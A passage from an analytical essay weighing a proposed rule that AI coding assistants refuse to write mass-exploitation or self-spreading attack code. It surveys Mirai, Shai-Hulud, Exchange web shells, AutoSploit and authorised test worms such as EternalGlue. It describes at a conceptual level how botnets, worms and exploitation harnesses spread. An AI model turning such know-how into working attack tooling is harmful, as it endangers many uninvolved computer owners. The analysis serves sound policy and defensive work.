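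By 10 March ESET had identified at least ten groups, most of them known for espionage, and had found web shells on more than 5,000 servers in over 115 countries. A *web shell* is a small script that an attacker leaves on a server in order to send the server commands later through an ordinary web address. ESET's count is a minimum because it covers only the servers the company could observe. The journalist Brian Krebs, citing unnamed sources, reported at least 30,000 affected organisations in the United States alone.

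Owners patched much faster than usual. Microsoft, using data from the security company RiskIQ, counted nearly 400,000 Exchange servers at the start of March and said that a little over 100,000 were still vulnerable on 9 March. But a patch doesn't remove a web shell already installed, so an attacker who had planted one on 3 March could still use it after the owner patched the server on 4 March.

The Exchange attackers could put off the human effort that, on Herley's account, keeps most attacks small, which helps to explain why they moved so quickly. They used software to place web shells on as many servers as possible before the owners installed the patch, and could decide later which servers held anything worth reading. Only the automated stage scaled, but the attackers needed the manual stage only on servers where they had something to gain.

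The shells were also dangerous themselves. Anyone who found one could use it without the exploit, provided they could work out its password if it had one. ESET could not rule out that some groups had taken over shells left by others. Criminals were installing ransomware on Exchange servers within about a week of the patch, so even an organisation that Hafnium had no interest in spying on could have its files encrypted.

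In April the US Department of Justice announced that the FBI had removed web shells from hundreds of servers in the United States. A federal court in Texas had authorised the operation. Agents copied each shell as evidence, then sent a command through it that made the server delete the shell. They removed only the shells that one early group had installed, and they neither patched the servers nor looked for other malicious software. The owners had not given permission, and the FBI tried to notify them afterwards.

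The operation is an awkward case for the mass-exploitation clause because the FBI, to protect computer owners, used software to enter many of their machines without permission. It used access that the attackers had already created and didn't need an exploit, so a careful reading of the clause might allow it. But an assistant looking only at the code would see commands going out to hundreds of strangers' servers and would have no way to check the warrant.

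### Control, intent and what could be undone

The Morris worm, WannaCry and the later Exchange attacks all hit victims nobody had singled out, through flaws that someone could have fixed beforehand. Several people had told Berkeley about the mail program's dangerous setting years before Morris used it. Patches were available before WannaCry and before most of the Exchange break-ins. In each case, the attackers turned a flaw that others could have known about into software that could attack each victim without a person directing it.

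The attackers did all of this without an AI model. Morris was a gifted student, and governments blame state-backed groups for WannaCry, NotPetya and the first Exchange attacks. The cases therefore provide a good deal of evidence about how much harm such code can do, but very little about how much of that harm an assistant's refusal would have prevented.

The three attacks differed most in who could stop them. Morris could not stop his worm, and a stranger stopped WannaCry largely by accident. The groups attacking Exchange could have halted their own break-ins by switching off their software, but none of them could halt the others. A harness leaves its operator in control of only their own attack, which does little to protect victims once ten groups are using the same flaw.

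Intent varied even more, from demonstration to extortion, sabotage and spying, and it is a poor guide to the damage. Morris seems to have wanted no damage, but he disrupted most of the main research centres in the United States. Hafnium meant to steal, but its early attacks reached relatively few organisations. Neither clause would have covered them, because Hafnium chose its victims for who they were. That omission could be serious if the stolen mail was valuable enough.

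Self-propagation also does not determine whether victims can recover. Restarting a machine removed the Morris worm, though the machine could be reinfected. Many victims of WannaCry and NotPetya could restore their files only from backups. The FBI could delete the web shells from Exchange servers months later, but it could not retrieve the copies of mail that attackers had already taken.

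## Is the scaling code dangerous, or only the exploit inside it?

An attacker who has a working exploit and a list of a thousand addresses needs little else to attack them all. A loop that runs the exploit on each address takes a few lines of code, and beginners' programming courses teach how to write one. On its own, the proposed line would allow an assistant to write the exploit, which takes skill, but not the loop, so a refusal would deny the attacker only the part he could easily write himself.

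This objection allows that scale can be dangerous. An attacker needs an exploit to break into any machine, and scaling code to avoid having to attack machines one at a time. For a rule about assistants, the important question is whether attackers lack the exploit or the scaling code. People have published scaling code for anyone to use several times, and the results give some idea of how scarce it was.

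### Metasploit and AutoSploit

Metasploit is a free toolkit, now owned by Rapid7, that gives penetration testers a large collection of exploits with a common set of controls. In September 2006 one of its developers announced db_autopwn, a command for running exploits automatically. He wrote in Rapid7's *Metasploit 3.0 Automated Exploitation* that the need for such automation came up repeatedly in his talks. The team removed the command in late 2011.

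The developers' stated reasons were about quality, not danger. HD Moore, the project's founder, wrote in Rapid7's *Six Ways to Automate Metasploit* (2011) that the command had started as a joke and was more likely to crash than to produce anything useful. Another developer, todb, told a user in *Re: db_autopwn command?* (2011) that automation belonged in scripts and programs outside the toolkit.

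Removing the db_autopwn command made little difference to what people could do. Moore's post lists six other ways to automate Metasploit, describes modules that run other modules as "trivial to create", and mentions a volunteer who was maintaining db_autopwn separately. The developer of Armitage, a graphical interface for Metasploit, built a similar feature that skipped exploits that were unreliable or meant for a different operating system. He wrote in Cobalt Strike's *The Origin of Armitage's Hail Mary Mass Exploitation Feature* that he saw "no real magic" in it.

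All this supports the objection, but the simple version worked badly, because an exploit used on the wrong kind of machine usually fails and may crash it. A useful harness has to match exploits to targets, which takes more thought than writing a loop, though apparently not much more.

AutoSploit, which appeared on 31 January 2018, automated the choice of targets as well. It connected Metasploit to Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Help Net Security's *AutoSploit* (2018) explains that the user entered a kind of software, and the program fetched a list of matching machines and tried a series of exploits on them. The mass-exploitation clause prohibits this because the targets came from a search, not from a list their owners had approved.

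The security expert Richard Bejtlich saw no legitimate reason for AutoSploit to put mass exploitation within reach of "script kiddies", people who run attack tools they couldn't write. "The tie to Shodan puts it over the edge," he wrote, as quoted in Wccftech's *Happy Day for Script Kiddies*. Others thought the alarm was overdone. An article reposted as Packet Storm's *Threat or menace?* points out that AutoSploit was 400 lines of code joining two well-known tools, and that people could already do much the same themselves. Bob Noel of the network company Plixer told Information Security Buzz that the tool contained no new attack but let less skilled people do substantial damage.

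By January 2019, AutoSploit was at version 3.0 and could find targets through two more search engines, according to KitPloit's *AutoSploit v3.0* (2019). No well-known attack seems to have depended on it. This fits the objection, since AutoSploit relied on exploits that Metasploit had already published. But the lack of known attacks is weak evidence, because a victim's records would normally show which exploit was used and not the script that launched it.

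### Mirai

Mirai, a botnet that appeared in August 2016, is a harder case for the objection because it contained hardly any exploit. It broke into cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying default passwords that owners had never changed. Its operators used the infected devices for *denial-of-service attacks*, which flood a target with so much traffic that ordinary users can't reach it. The main study of the outbreak is *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017).

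Each device infected with Mirai probed random addresses and tried logins from a list of 62 username and password pairs. When a login worked, the device reported it to a server, and a separate program logged in and installed Mirai. The botnet was therefore a hybrid of worm and harness, because infected devices found new victims but the operator's own computers installed the malware. Shutting those computers down would have stopped the spread. A self-propagation clause applied to one program at a time could miss this design, because neither the scanner nor the installer copies itself.

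Antonakakis and colleagues tracked Mirai by watching 4.7 million internet addresses for its distinctive probes and counting the devices scanning at the start of each hour. Mirai infected about 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours and levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 in September. On 30 September, somebody published its source code on a hackers' forum.

Antonakakis and colleagues report no rise in the number of infected devices soon after Mirai's source code was published, which suggests that scaling code was not the main thing attackers lacked. The total jumped to 600,000 only at the end of November 2016, after someone added an exploit for a flaw in home routers. By late February 2017 it had fallen to about 100,000. This was probably in part because copies of Mirai were competing for the same devices, and each shut out rival malware, including other versions of itself. Some internet providers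 also seem to have cleaned up their networks.

The release did change who could run such a botnet. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure. On 21 October, three weeks after the release, one group attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix, Twitter and other sites. That group's samples showed no sign of further development, yet its peak traffic at one large American internet provider was slightly higher than the original botnet's. So somebody who apparently added nothing to the published code had a botnet about as large as its author's. But the researchers could not tie each group to a different operator, and the author may have run more than one.

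People kept copying Mirai's code for years. *Tracking Mirai variants* (Liu and Wang, 2018) drew on more than 32,000 samples. The antivirus company Avast examined seven variants that one person had published in July 2018 and found that they differed little from the original. Avast's *Hacker creates seven new variants of the Mirai botnet* describes inexperienced hackers making small changes to the code, building botnets and sometimes renting them out. For these hackers, the scaling code was scarce, or at least more trouble to write than to copy.

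BASHLITE, an older family of malware, guessed factory passwords as Mirai did, but it had a shorter list and a slower scanner, and it never became as notorious. The comparison gives a rough idea of how much good scaling code mattered, though it can't separate the effect of Mirai's faster scanner from that of its longer list.

### Shai-Hulud

The Shai-Hulud worm spreads through npm, a public registry of ready-made JavaScript code packages. Once it runs on a programmer's computer, it steals passwords and access keys and uses them to publish infected versions of the packages that programmer maintains. Those versions infect the computers of others who install them. The worm reaches a new machine only when a person or an automated build system installs or updates a package, and build systems often do this without anyone watching. This places Shai-Hulud close to the boundary between worms and viruses,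 another reason for the self-propagation clause to state which it covers.

The worm struck in September and November 2025, affecting hundreds of packages and probably thousands of developers, according to SecurityWeek's *First Shai-Hulud Worm Clones Emerge*. Researchers attribute a new series of attacks, which began in April 2026, to a group called TeamPCP. On 11 May the group put malicious code into 42 packages from the TanStack project within six minutes. By the end of the day, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team had found infected versions of 169 npm packages.

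TeamPCP published the worm's source code on GitHub the next evening, with instructions. SecurityWeek's *TeamPCP Ups the Game, Releases Shai-Hulud Worm's Source Code* reports that the group also announced a contest with the criminal forum BreachForums, promising money to whoever used the worm to cause the most damage. GitHub removed the code, but others had already copied it. Datadog Security Labs analysed a copy and called it "a complete, production-grade offensive framework". The code had separate parts for loading the malware, collecting secrets, sending them out, and infecting packages and repositories, which made it much more than a few lines around an exploit.

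Small-scale copying began within days. SecurityWeek describes one attacker who published four malicious packages, only one of them a direct copy of the worm, with about 2,600 weekly downloads in total. The first large wave to use the released code came on 1 June, when a version called Miasma infected at least 32 packages from the software company Red Hat. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) reports that a variant reached 57 more two days later. Hartman considers the code "operational in other hands", but the security companies he cites say only that they can't rule out a copycat, so TeamPCP might have carried out these attacks itself.

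The size of later waves doesn't show how much the release mattered. The largest number of infected packages Unit 42 recorded in one hour was 323, a week after the release, but Unit 42 attributes that wave to TeamPCP, which already had the code. The prize money also gave people a motive that publication alone would not have. According to the security company Dataminr, an unknown person released what they claimed was the full Miasma toolkit on 9 June. That second release made later attacks even harder to trace.

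In August 2026, the ChainDrop worm hit more than 400 npm packages with two billion combined monthly installations, according to *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026). TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives a higher count and calls the worm a variant of Shai-Hulud.

Other attacks with related code were far smaller. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September researchers found an already documented Shai-Hulud payload in only four package releases. *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (Mishcon de Reya, 2026) reports that on 8 October an infected version of one package, with about 12,000 weekly downloads, lasted roughly 11 minutes before researchers detected it. ChainDrop's attackers had got into accounts behind several popular packages, which suggests that where a worm starts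 matters at least as much as the worm itself.

A November attack on GitHub shows that an attacker can reach thousands of projects without a worm. Using 4,837 hijacked accounts, the attacker made malicious changes to 8,093 repositories in about 40 hours, or some 200 an hour, according to *Хакеры захватили 4837 аккаунтов GitHub и внедрили похититель секретов в тысячи репозиториев* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. The malicious script is known to have run in at least 1,806 of them. Nothing in the report suggests that the code spread itself. The repository total can't be ranked against package totals because repositories and packages aren't equivalent.

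He did need a stock of stolen accounts. Accounts caught up in a separate attack in October were about 1,000 times more likely than others to appear in this one. A worm like Shai-Hulud replenishes its own stock, because each victim's keys give it access to more packages. The November attack also exposes a gap in the mass-exploitation clause. Using a stolen password needn't involve any flaw in the software, so it isn't an exploit in the sense used here, and a strict reading of the clause would allow an assistant to write the attacker's script.

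### BlueKeep

In May 2019 Microsoft patched a flaw in Windows' remote-desktop service known as BlueKeep. It let an outsider run code on a computer without a password, and Microsoft warned that it was "wormable", meaning a worm could use it to spread without any action by users. The company even issued patches for Windows XP, which it had stopped supporting years before. Metasploit's developers published an exploit in September. By early November criminals were using BlueKeep to install cryptocurrency miners, but they worked from lists of targets, and no major worm appeared.

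Mirai's scaling code had been public for three years, so a shortage of such code doesn't explain the gap. Patching explains part of it, but scans that summer still found several hundred thousand vulnerable machines exposed to the internet. That is probably more than Code Red infected in 2001, and enough for a large outbreak.

The exploit's unreliability is a better explanation. The Metasploit version required the user to enter details of the target by hand, and wrong details could crash the target's machine. The November attacks were discovered because decoy computers run by the researcher Kevin Beaumont kept crashing.

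Unreliability can hurt a worm far more than a harness, so criminals with an unreliable exploit have good reason to use a harness on a list of targets instead. Suppose an exploit succeeds once in ten attempts and otherwise crashes the machine, which then restarts. In the earlier example of 100,000 vulnerable machines, the harness would compromise 1,000 an hour instead of 10,000 and have 10,000 after ten hours. The worm's compromise rate, K, would fall from 1.8 to 0.18. After ten hours it would be running on only six machines, and it would need about 64 hours to infect half of them, instead of 6.4. Each success would also come with nine crashes, which would alert the owners.

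Motive is harder to judge. Cryptocurrency mining pays best when nobody notices it, and a worm attracts attention, as WannaCry did. Several security companies built working BlueKeep exploits within weeks, so a well-funded attacker could probably have built one too. It is therefore more likely that nobody with the skill wanted a worm enough to release one than that unreliable exploits stopped them.

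### How much each kind of code adds

The objection is largely right about harnesses. Someone who can program needs perhaps a day to build one around an exploit that already works, and someone who can't program has been able to download one since at least 2018. An assistant could still save a skilled attacker some hours, which can matter when owners install a new patch as quickly as they did with Exchange. But a rule against writing harnesses keeps little from attackers by itself, so the case for it has to rest on something else, such as how easy harnesses are to recognise or what happens when an assistant runs one.

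The objection is much weaker for worms. Shai-Hulud's spreading code was substantial, and people reused Mirai's for years with only small changes, which suggests that many of those people could not or would not have written it themselves. Asking whether the danger lies in the spreading code or in the exploit also makes little sense for these two families, because Mirai mostly guessed passwords, and Shai-Hulud's theft of keys is both its payload and its means of spreading.

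Even so, an assistant that refuses to write a worm withholds less once similar code is public. A would-be attacker then needs help adapting that code, by adding a new exploit or getting past the latest detection. Mirai reached its peak of 600,000 devices when somebody added a new exploit to existing code. A self-propagation clause that covered only writing a worm from scratch would have let an assistant add that exploit, so the clause also needs to cover changes that help an existing worm spread.

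## Who needs mass scanning or self-spreading code for legitimate work?

Honest users also want software that can reach thousands of machines. Researchers count how many computers still have a particular flaw, companies check their own networks for it, and a few have deliberately released worms on those networks. The wording of the proposed line's two clauses largely determines how much of this work it would stop.

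### Surveys of the whole internet

IPv4, the older and still common form of internet address, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, few enough for one computer to contact them all. In 2010 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, needed three servers and about three months to find which addresses offered encrypted websites. *ZMap* (Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman, 2013) presented a free program that can run such a survey from one ordinary server in under 45 minutes.

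ZMap saves time by sending one small packet to each address and keeping no record of which addresses it has tried. It scans addresses in a scrambled order so that it doesn't flood any one network with traffic. Even when ZMap runs at full speed, a network of 256 addresses receives a packet only about every ten seconds. But a scan misses roughly 2 per cent of the machines it is looking for.

Durumeric and colleagues used one such scan to find 3.4 million devices with known flaws in UPnP, a feature that helps home devices find each other. Other scans located at least 79 per cent of Tor's bridges, which are entry points to the anonymity network whose addresses Tor keeps private so that censors can't block them. Scanning can therefore do harm without breaking into anything, and the proposed line would not cover that harm.

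*Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers had based 307 papers on ZMap data by April 2024. But security companies now send far more ZMap traffic than universities do, and ZMap accounts for about a third of all internet-wide scanning. The largest source of ZMap traffic is Google's cloud service, where the security company Palo Alto Networks runs a product that shows businesses which of their machines outsiders can see, including some they may not know they have. RiskIQ, which supplied Microsoft's counts of unpatched Exchange servers, and the non-profit Shadowserver also use ZMap. Several countries, including Britain, use such data to find and warn organisations at risk.

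The effect of such warnings is harder to judge. Browsers use files called certificates to check a website's identity. In 2013 Durumeric and colleagues found 44,600 certificates with keys that outsiders could work out, 20 per cent fewer than in 2011. They had set up automatic alerts so they could try to contact the owners of any new ones that browsers trusted, but browsers trusted only four of the 44,600. Owners also replace certificates when they expire, so the fall is poor evidence that warnings work.

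Researchers can't ask the owners of billions of addresses for permission in advance, and the internet has no standard signal for declining a scan. Durumeric and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers identify themselves on a web page and in the records for the addresses they scan from, explain their purpose, scan no more than they need to, and promptly exclude anyone who objects. Over a year and about 200 scans, 145 recipients contacted them, and they excluded 0.11 per cent of public addresses at the owners' request. Fifteen replies were hostile, and in two cases someone retaliated by flooding the university's network with traffic. The small number of complaints suggests that the scans bothered few people, although most owners probably never noticed them.

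Attackers use ZMap too. Between 2021 and 2023, versions of the Mirai and Medusa botnets incorporated it. But attackers already have the program, so an assistant that refused to help with scanning would mostly obstruct researchers and security companies.

In 2012 an anonymous group built the Carna botnet by logging in to thousands of devices with default passwords, and used it for what the group called an "Internet Census". The devices looked for more devices to take over and scanned the internet for three months. The group said Carna could survey every address for one service in about an hour. ZMap matched that speed the following year without using anyone else's equipment, so the group's best excuse, that nobody could do such a survey otherwise, no longer held. Like Mirai, Carna relied on default passwords, so the mass-exploitation clause would cover it only if the wording included passwords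 as well as exploits.

### Tests of one large network

Some organisations have to check tens of thousands of machines whenever somebody announces a serious flaw. A Maersk employee told Computer Weekly that NotPetya infected 55,000 of the company's ordinary computers and 7,000 servers. In 2003 the US Navy and Marine Corps were building an internal network for 400,000 users.

A limit of 1,000 targets would prevent Maersk from testing even 2 per cent of its own computers in one run, but an attacker could still break into 1,000 small clinics. A lower limit would obstruct more legitimate work, and an attacker could get round any limit by running the program again with new addresses.

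Many of these checks only look up which version of a program each machine runs. That can mislead, because some suppliers fix a flaw without changing the version number, so testers sometimes try the exploit itself. Software that does this across a company is an exploitation harness, but using it this way is not mass exploitation as defined here, because the tester chooses the machines based on who owns them.

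Asking for an approved list of targets is a better test than counting targets, but companies often don't know everything they own, which is why they pay for scans from outside. A tester may start with only the company's name and a few addresses, and the search can turn up machines that belong to a supplier. An assistant could help with the search but wait to help with exploits until someone has confirmed who owns each machine. Checking would add a delay, but a careful tester needs to do it anyway.

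### Worms that companies release on themselves

Penetration testers who get into one machine usually try to move on to others, as a real attacker would. Infection Monkey automates this. The security company GuardiCore took the idea from Chaos Monkey, a program Netflix used to shut down its own servers at random and check that its service survived. In GuardiCore's paper about the tool, *Unleash The Infection Monkey*, Ziv and Goldberg concede that human testers also study how an intruder could spread, but argue that such testers are expensive and that their reports are often out of date when they arrive.

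Infection Monkey starts on one machine, looks for others it can reach, and tries passwords and a few exploits on them. If a password or exploit works, the tool installs a copy of itself on that machine, and the copy does the same. The project describes it as a "configurable network worm" (reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Infection Monkey*), so it clearly falls under the self-propagation clause.

In one test, GuardiCore ran Infection Monkey on a company's network to show the security team whether its colleagues had stopped using some old shared passwords. GuardiCore gave the tool those passwords and released it on a single machine. It soon infected three others, and one of those led to several more. It reached 111 of the 176 machines visible on the network, including some in sections that its control server could not contact directly. The results also helped the security team track down machines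 with no recorded owner.

NCC Group, a British security company, rebuilt NotPetya for a client. In June 2017, soon after the attack, the client asked for a harmless copy to release on its own network. It had assumed its defences would stop NotPetya but did not want to rely on that assumption (Whitehouse, 2017, *EternalGlue part one*). NCC Group later named the client as Trafigura, a commodities trading company.

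The makers of both worms limited what the worms could do. The table draws on Whitehouse's account, an Infosecurity Magazine report of a talk by EternalGlue's developers, and *Frequently asked questions* from Akamai, which now distributes Infection Monkey.

| | Infection Monkey | EternalGlue |
|---|---|---|
| Where it may spread | Addresses or local networks that the user selects, except any the user blocks | Addresses on an approved list |
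| How it limits its spread | Maximum number of steps from the first machine, and a quota of victims | A mechanism to avoid overloading the network |
| What stops it | The user's command, or having no more victims to infect | The client's command, or losing contact with its server |
| Payload | Optional simulations, such as reversible encryption of chosen files | Reporting only, with nothing that destroys data |
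| Exploits | None that its makers expect to crash a machine | Some of NotPetya's, including EternalBlue |
| Who can get it | Anyone, including the source code | NCC Group's clients |

Some of these limits are weaker than they look. A maximum number of steps does not cap the number of victims. If each machine can infect 20 new ones, two steps are enough for 420 infections. Stopping every copy of Infection Monkey can take up to two minutes. Akamai's *Cryptojacker simulation* warns that an optional payload that imitates cryptocurrency mining could make working systems unstable. In the version that Ziv and Goldberg describe, a copy that could not reach its server carried on with stored settings. EternalGlue stops when it loses contact, which is safer because a copy that escapes the company's network will probably lose contact.

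Even with these precautions, the client's staff worried about having to rebuild the network, and the client said managers would never have approved the test if the kill switches hadn't convinced them. NCC Group spent about a year testing EternalGlue with the client, whose antivirus software stopped the early attempts. The client, not NCC Group, ran the program. Whitehouse warned that EternalBlue's success rate could be as low as one in ten.

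Brough's *EternalGlue revisited*, an article for NCC Group, describes two tests of the worm on a client's networks. In the first, on an engineering network isolated from the rest of the company, the worm started with few privileges on one machine and found three that lacked a patch. Within ten minutes it had used stolen passwords to spread through the whole department, and by the time the client stopped it after 45 minutes, it had infected all 107 machines. In a later test on the company's main network, a security setting slowed the worm at first, but a configuration mistake in a software development network then let it infect more than 200 machines in 15 minutes.

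An ordinary check for missing patches would have shown that three of the 107 machines were vulnerable, but not how an intruder could get from those three to all the others, or how little time the defenders would have. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the client said at the developers' talk that nobody had known how long an attack would take.

Finding this out may not have required a worm. A company could install a fixed program on every computer, record which others each one can log in to, and calculate the possible routes. That would reveal many of the same weaknesses, but it would miss machines the company had forgotten and could only estimate how fast a worm would spread. A skilled tester working by hand could find the forgotten machines, though more slowly. Self-propagation makes these tests more realistic and easier to repeat, but other methods can provide much of the same information.

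Two people took four months to develop EternalGlue, which had more than 20,000 lines of code, even though they had a working worm to copy. This is further evidence that building a dependable worm takes considerable skill, although an attacker wouldn't need to build the safeguards. The developers ruled out publishing the code because other people could remove those safeguards. GuardiCore did publish Infection Monkey's code, but left out the most dangerous exploits.

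An assistant that wrote a worm limited to a list of approved addresses for an honest company would face the same problem, because deleting the list is much easier than writing the code that spreads. The problem is smaller for a harness, because an attacker could easily write one anyway.

### Worms meant to help

In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in Windows. About a week later another worm, Welchia, spread through the same flaw, removed Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch. Its author apparently meant to help but hadn't asked anyone for permission.

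Welchia did a great deal of damage. Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* explains that when many computers on one network downloaded the patch at once, the traffic could bring the network down. Pearson (2003), in *Urgent*, a notice to university security staff, passed on reports that the worm's probes for new victims were enough to cause serious slowdowns. *Welchia Hits State Department Computers* reports that the worm disrupted the department's system for screening visa applicants. IT Business' *Fear of a white hat* reports trouble at Air Canada and says that in some cases Welchia caused nearly as many problems as Blaster.

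The Navy's antivirus software had kept Blaster out, so its network didn't need Welchia to remove it, but the software did not yet recognise Welchia. Welchia brought web services on 50,000 computers almost to a standstill, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). The Navy had spent a month testing Microsoft's patch, because earlier patches had caused problems, and was about to install it. An official later wished it had done so two days sooner. The delay was too long, but the Navy had a sensible reason for it that Welchia's author could not have known.

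Nine years earlier, the virus researcher Vesselin Bontchev had set out twelve objections to such programs in *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?*, based on replies from an online forum about viruses. Several apply to Welchia. A program's author cannot control where it goes, test it on every system it will reach, or recall every copy after finding a mistake. The program uses other people's computing resources and changes their data without permission. Someone else can add a harmful payload. Asking each owner first doesn't fully solve the problem, because a request that interrupts a computer controlling hospital equipment could delay something urgent.

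Another objection is that an ordinary program could do any useful job that a virus does, without the risks of replication. This objection is harder to answer than the complaints about control because better engineering would not resolve it. The FBI, for example, deleted web shells from hundreds of Exchange servers without releasing a worm.

Fred Cohen, an early virus researcher, was the best-known defender of beneficial viruses. He pointed out that a virus doesn't have to do harm to meet the definition, and suggested one that would compress the programs it infected to save disk space. He also offered $1,000 for the first clearly useful virus, but according to the undated article *Are There Good Viruses?* he had not yet paid it. An ordinary compression program could save the same space, and cheaper disks soon made the saving less important.

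Bontchev thought that much of the disagreement came from different definitions of a virus. Cohen's mathematical definition was so broad that it included a file manager used to copy itself. Useful viruses plainly exist under that definition, but most have little in common with Welchia. Bontchev believed that self-replicating programs could be acceptable under certain conditions. His examples included automatic updates to an operating system and an early worm at Xerox's PARC laboratory.

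An authorised worm such as EternalGlue avoids many of the twelve objections, because it runs only where the owner has agreed and the owner can stop it. The objection that an ordinary program could do the same job is also weaker against EternalGlue than against Welchia. Welchia spread to deliver a patch that Microsoft could deliver without a worm, but EternalGlue's purpose was to let its client see how a worm would spread.

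### The cost of each clause

If the mass-exploitation clause prohibits breaking into machines without their owners' agreement, it prevents very little legitimate work. Internet surveys can continue because they don't break in, and companies can still test their own networks. The clause would stop well-meant intrusions like Carna's. The FBI had a court order for its intrusion, but few people do. The greater harm would be to authorised testers whom an assistant refuses because it can't confirm that the owner agreed.

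The self-propagation clause would prohibit some work of proven value, but few people do that work. Akamai says hundreds of IT teams have used Infection Monkey since 2017. Most presumably only need to run it and change its settings. An assistant working as an agent would have to leave the launch to a person, because the clause covers running such code as well as writing it. Programmers who build or adapt these tools would lose more. NCC Group went on to run similar tests for a number of other clients, so the loss would be real even if only a handful of firms bore it. A developer could exempt those firms through verified access, but any worm an assistant wrote for them would be just as dangerous if it leaked.

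## Is scalability the clearest mark of a weapon?

A "weapon" here is code that would do far more harm if used maliciously than good if used honestly. A sign of malicious code is *sufficient* if all code that has it is a weapon, and *necessary* if all weapons have it. A bright line needs a sign that is close to sufficient, because the assistant will refuse whenever the sign is present. The sign doesn't have to be necessary, since a developer can write other rules for weapons that lack it, but a line that misses most serious harm is of little use.

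### The argument for yes

The case for treating scalability as that sign has four premises:

1. An attack does more harm the more machines it reaches.
2. A scalable attack hits people whom nobody selected, most of whom have nothing the attacker wants.
3. Once the code is running on many machines, its author can no longer control it.
4. Defenders gain little from having such code.

If all four are true, refusing to write scalable attack code prevents a lot of harm to bystanders with little downside. But the claims about control and defenders fit worms much better than harnesses, because operators can switch harnesses off and many companies use them on their own networks.

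A comparison of two spying operations seems to support the claim about unselected victims. *Responsible Cyber Offense* (Adams, Aitel and colleagues, 2021) contrasts the SolarWinds operation, discovered in December 2020, with the Exchange attacks a few months later. In the first, Russian state hackers added a backdoor, a secret way in, to SolarWinds network software. The backdoor reached thousands of organisations, but the hackers disabled almost all the copies without using them and concentrated on a small number of networks. The Exchange attackers put backdoors with easily guessed passwords on any vulnerable server they could find, which left tens of thousands of networks open to ransomware gangs. Adams and colleagues call the first operation "somewhat responsible" and the second irresponsible.

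Their account of the Exchange attacks is too simple in places. They say the attackers installed backdoors on hundreds of thousands of servers, although Microsoft counted fewer than 400,000 Exchange servers in total and other estimates of victims were far lower. They also describe a single operation, but ESET saw at least ten groups at work.

A bigger difficulty for the argument is that both operations scaled. One tampered SolarWinds product opened thousands of networks at little extra cost for each, so that operation fits Herley's definition as well as the Exchange attacks do. Adams and colleagues prefer the SolarWinds operation because the Russians then chose a few targets and shut off the backdoor in the other networks. Silverado Policy Accelerator's *How Should the U.S. Respond to the SolarWinds and Microsoft Hacks?* (2021) likewise says the two operations may have had similar goals but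 differed completely in execution. In this pair of cases, the choice of targets separates the careful operation from the reckless one better than scale does. Neither clause of the proposed line would cover the SolarWinds backdoor, which customers received through the company's ordinary updates.

Adams and colleagues also want to restrict worms rather than ban them. They call for clear limits on where a worm can go, a kill switch that works at all times, and checks that stop it from running on prohibited targets. In almost all cases, they write, "a smarter worm is a safer and more responsible worm". But their advice is for governments, which will carry out offensive operations anyway and can test their tools on replica networks first. An AI coding assistant, by contrast, can't stop a user from removing the limits.

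### What the loss figures show

The best available data for testing whether harm grows with reach come from Tom Johansmeyer, a University of Kent researcher who used to lead a firm that calculates insured losses from catastrophes. His *Rewriting History* (2026) lists 24 "cyber catastrophes" between 1998 and 2024 that each cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. His final figures total $356 billion. The table below sorts the events by how the code spread. Johansmeyer does not sort them this way, so the table relies on what is generally known about each one.

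| How it spread | Events | Loss in 2025 dollars | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worms that could spread without anyone opening a file (Code Red, Nimda, Slammer, Sasser, Conficker, WannaCry, NotPetya) | 7 | $45 billion | 13% |
| Email worms, which usually needed someone to open an attachment (Melissa, ILOVEYOU, Klez, SirCam, SoBig, Swen, Mimail, Yaha, MyDoom) | 9 | $280 billion | 79% |
| A virus that infected program files (Chernobyl) | 1 | $2 billion | 1% |
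| Malicious programs that operators sent out, mostly by email (Storm Worm, Zeus, CryptoLocker) | 3 | $24 billion | 7% |
| Mass exploitation (MOVEit) | 1 | $1 billion | Under 1% |
| Attacks on a single supplier (Change Healthcare, CDK) | 2 | $3 billion | 1% |
| A faulty software update, not an attack (CrowdStrike) | 1 | $2 billion | Under 1% |

Some events belong partly in two rows. Nimda also spread by email, for example, and Klez could run on some computers as soon as the user previewed the message.

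Worms of both kinds account for 16 of the 24 events and 91 per cent of the losses, which at face value is strong evidence for the premise. But email worms caused most of those losses. A strict reading of the self-propagation clause excludes code that a person has to start, so it covers only 13 per cent of the losses. Anyone who uses this history to justify the clause should therefore word it to include email worms.

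The figures barely support the mass-exploitation clause. The only mass-exploitation event on Johansmeyer's list is MOVEit, in which criminals used a flaw in file-transfer software to steal data from many organisations in 2023. He chose an estimate of $1 billion for it, although another estimate was $15.8 billion. His list doesn't include the Exchange attacks or Mirai.

The list also can't show whether wide attacks do more harm than narrow ones, because Johansmeyer excludes large losses that fell on a single victim. He explains in The Loop's *surprising stats the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes*, which describes an earlier version of the list, that the attack on the credit agency Equifax cost $1.4 billion but did not affect enough organisations to qualify. Because the list selects for breadth, it is likely to consist mostly of attacks that spread.

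The old estimates are very weak, as Johansmeyer admits. Events from 1998 to 2004 make up 82 per cent of the total, and many of the figures come from popular articles about the worst viruses, and these articles often repeat one another. For the Chernobyl virus, his only source gave a range from $250 million to "Several Billions". He chose $1 billion before adjusting for inflation and says it would be fair to call this "loosely ring-fenced guesswork". For Melissa, he rejected the FBI's figure of $80 million as an outlier and used $1.3 billion, about 16 times as much. His totals are also inconsistent, since a summary by category elsewhere in the paper adds up to $378 billion.

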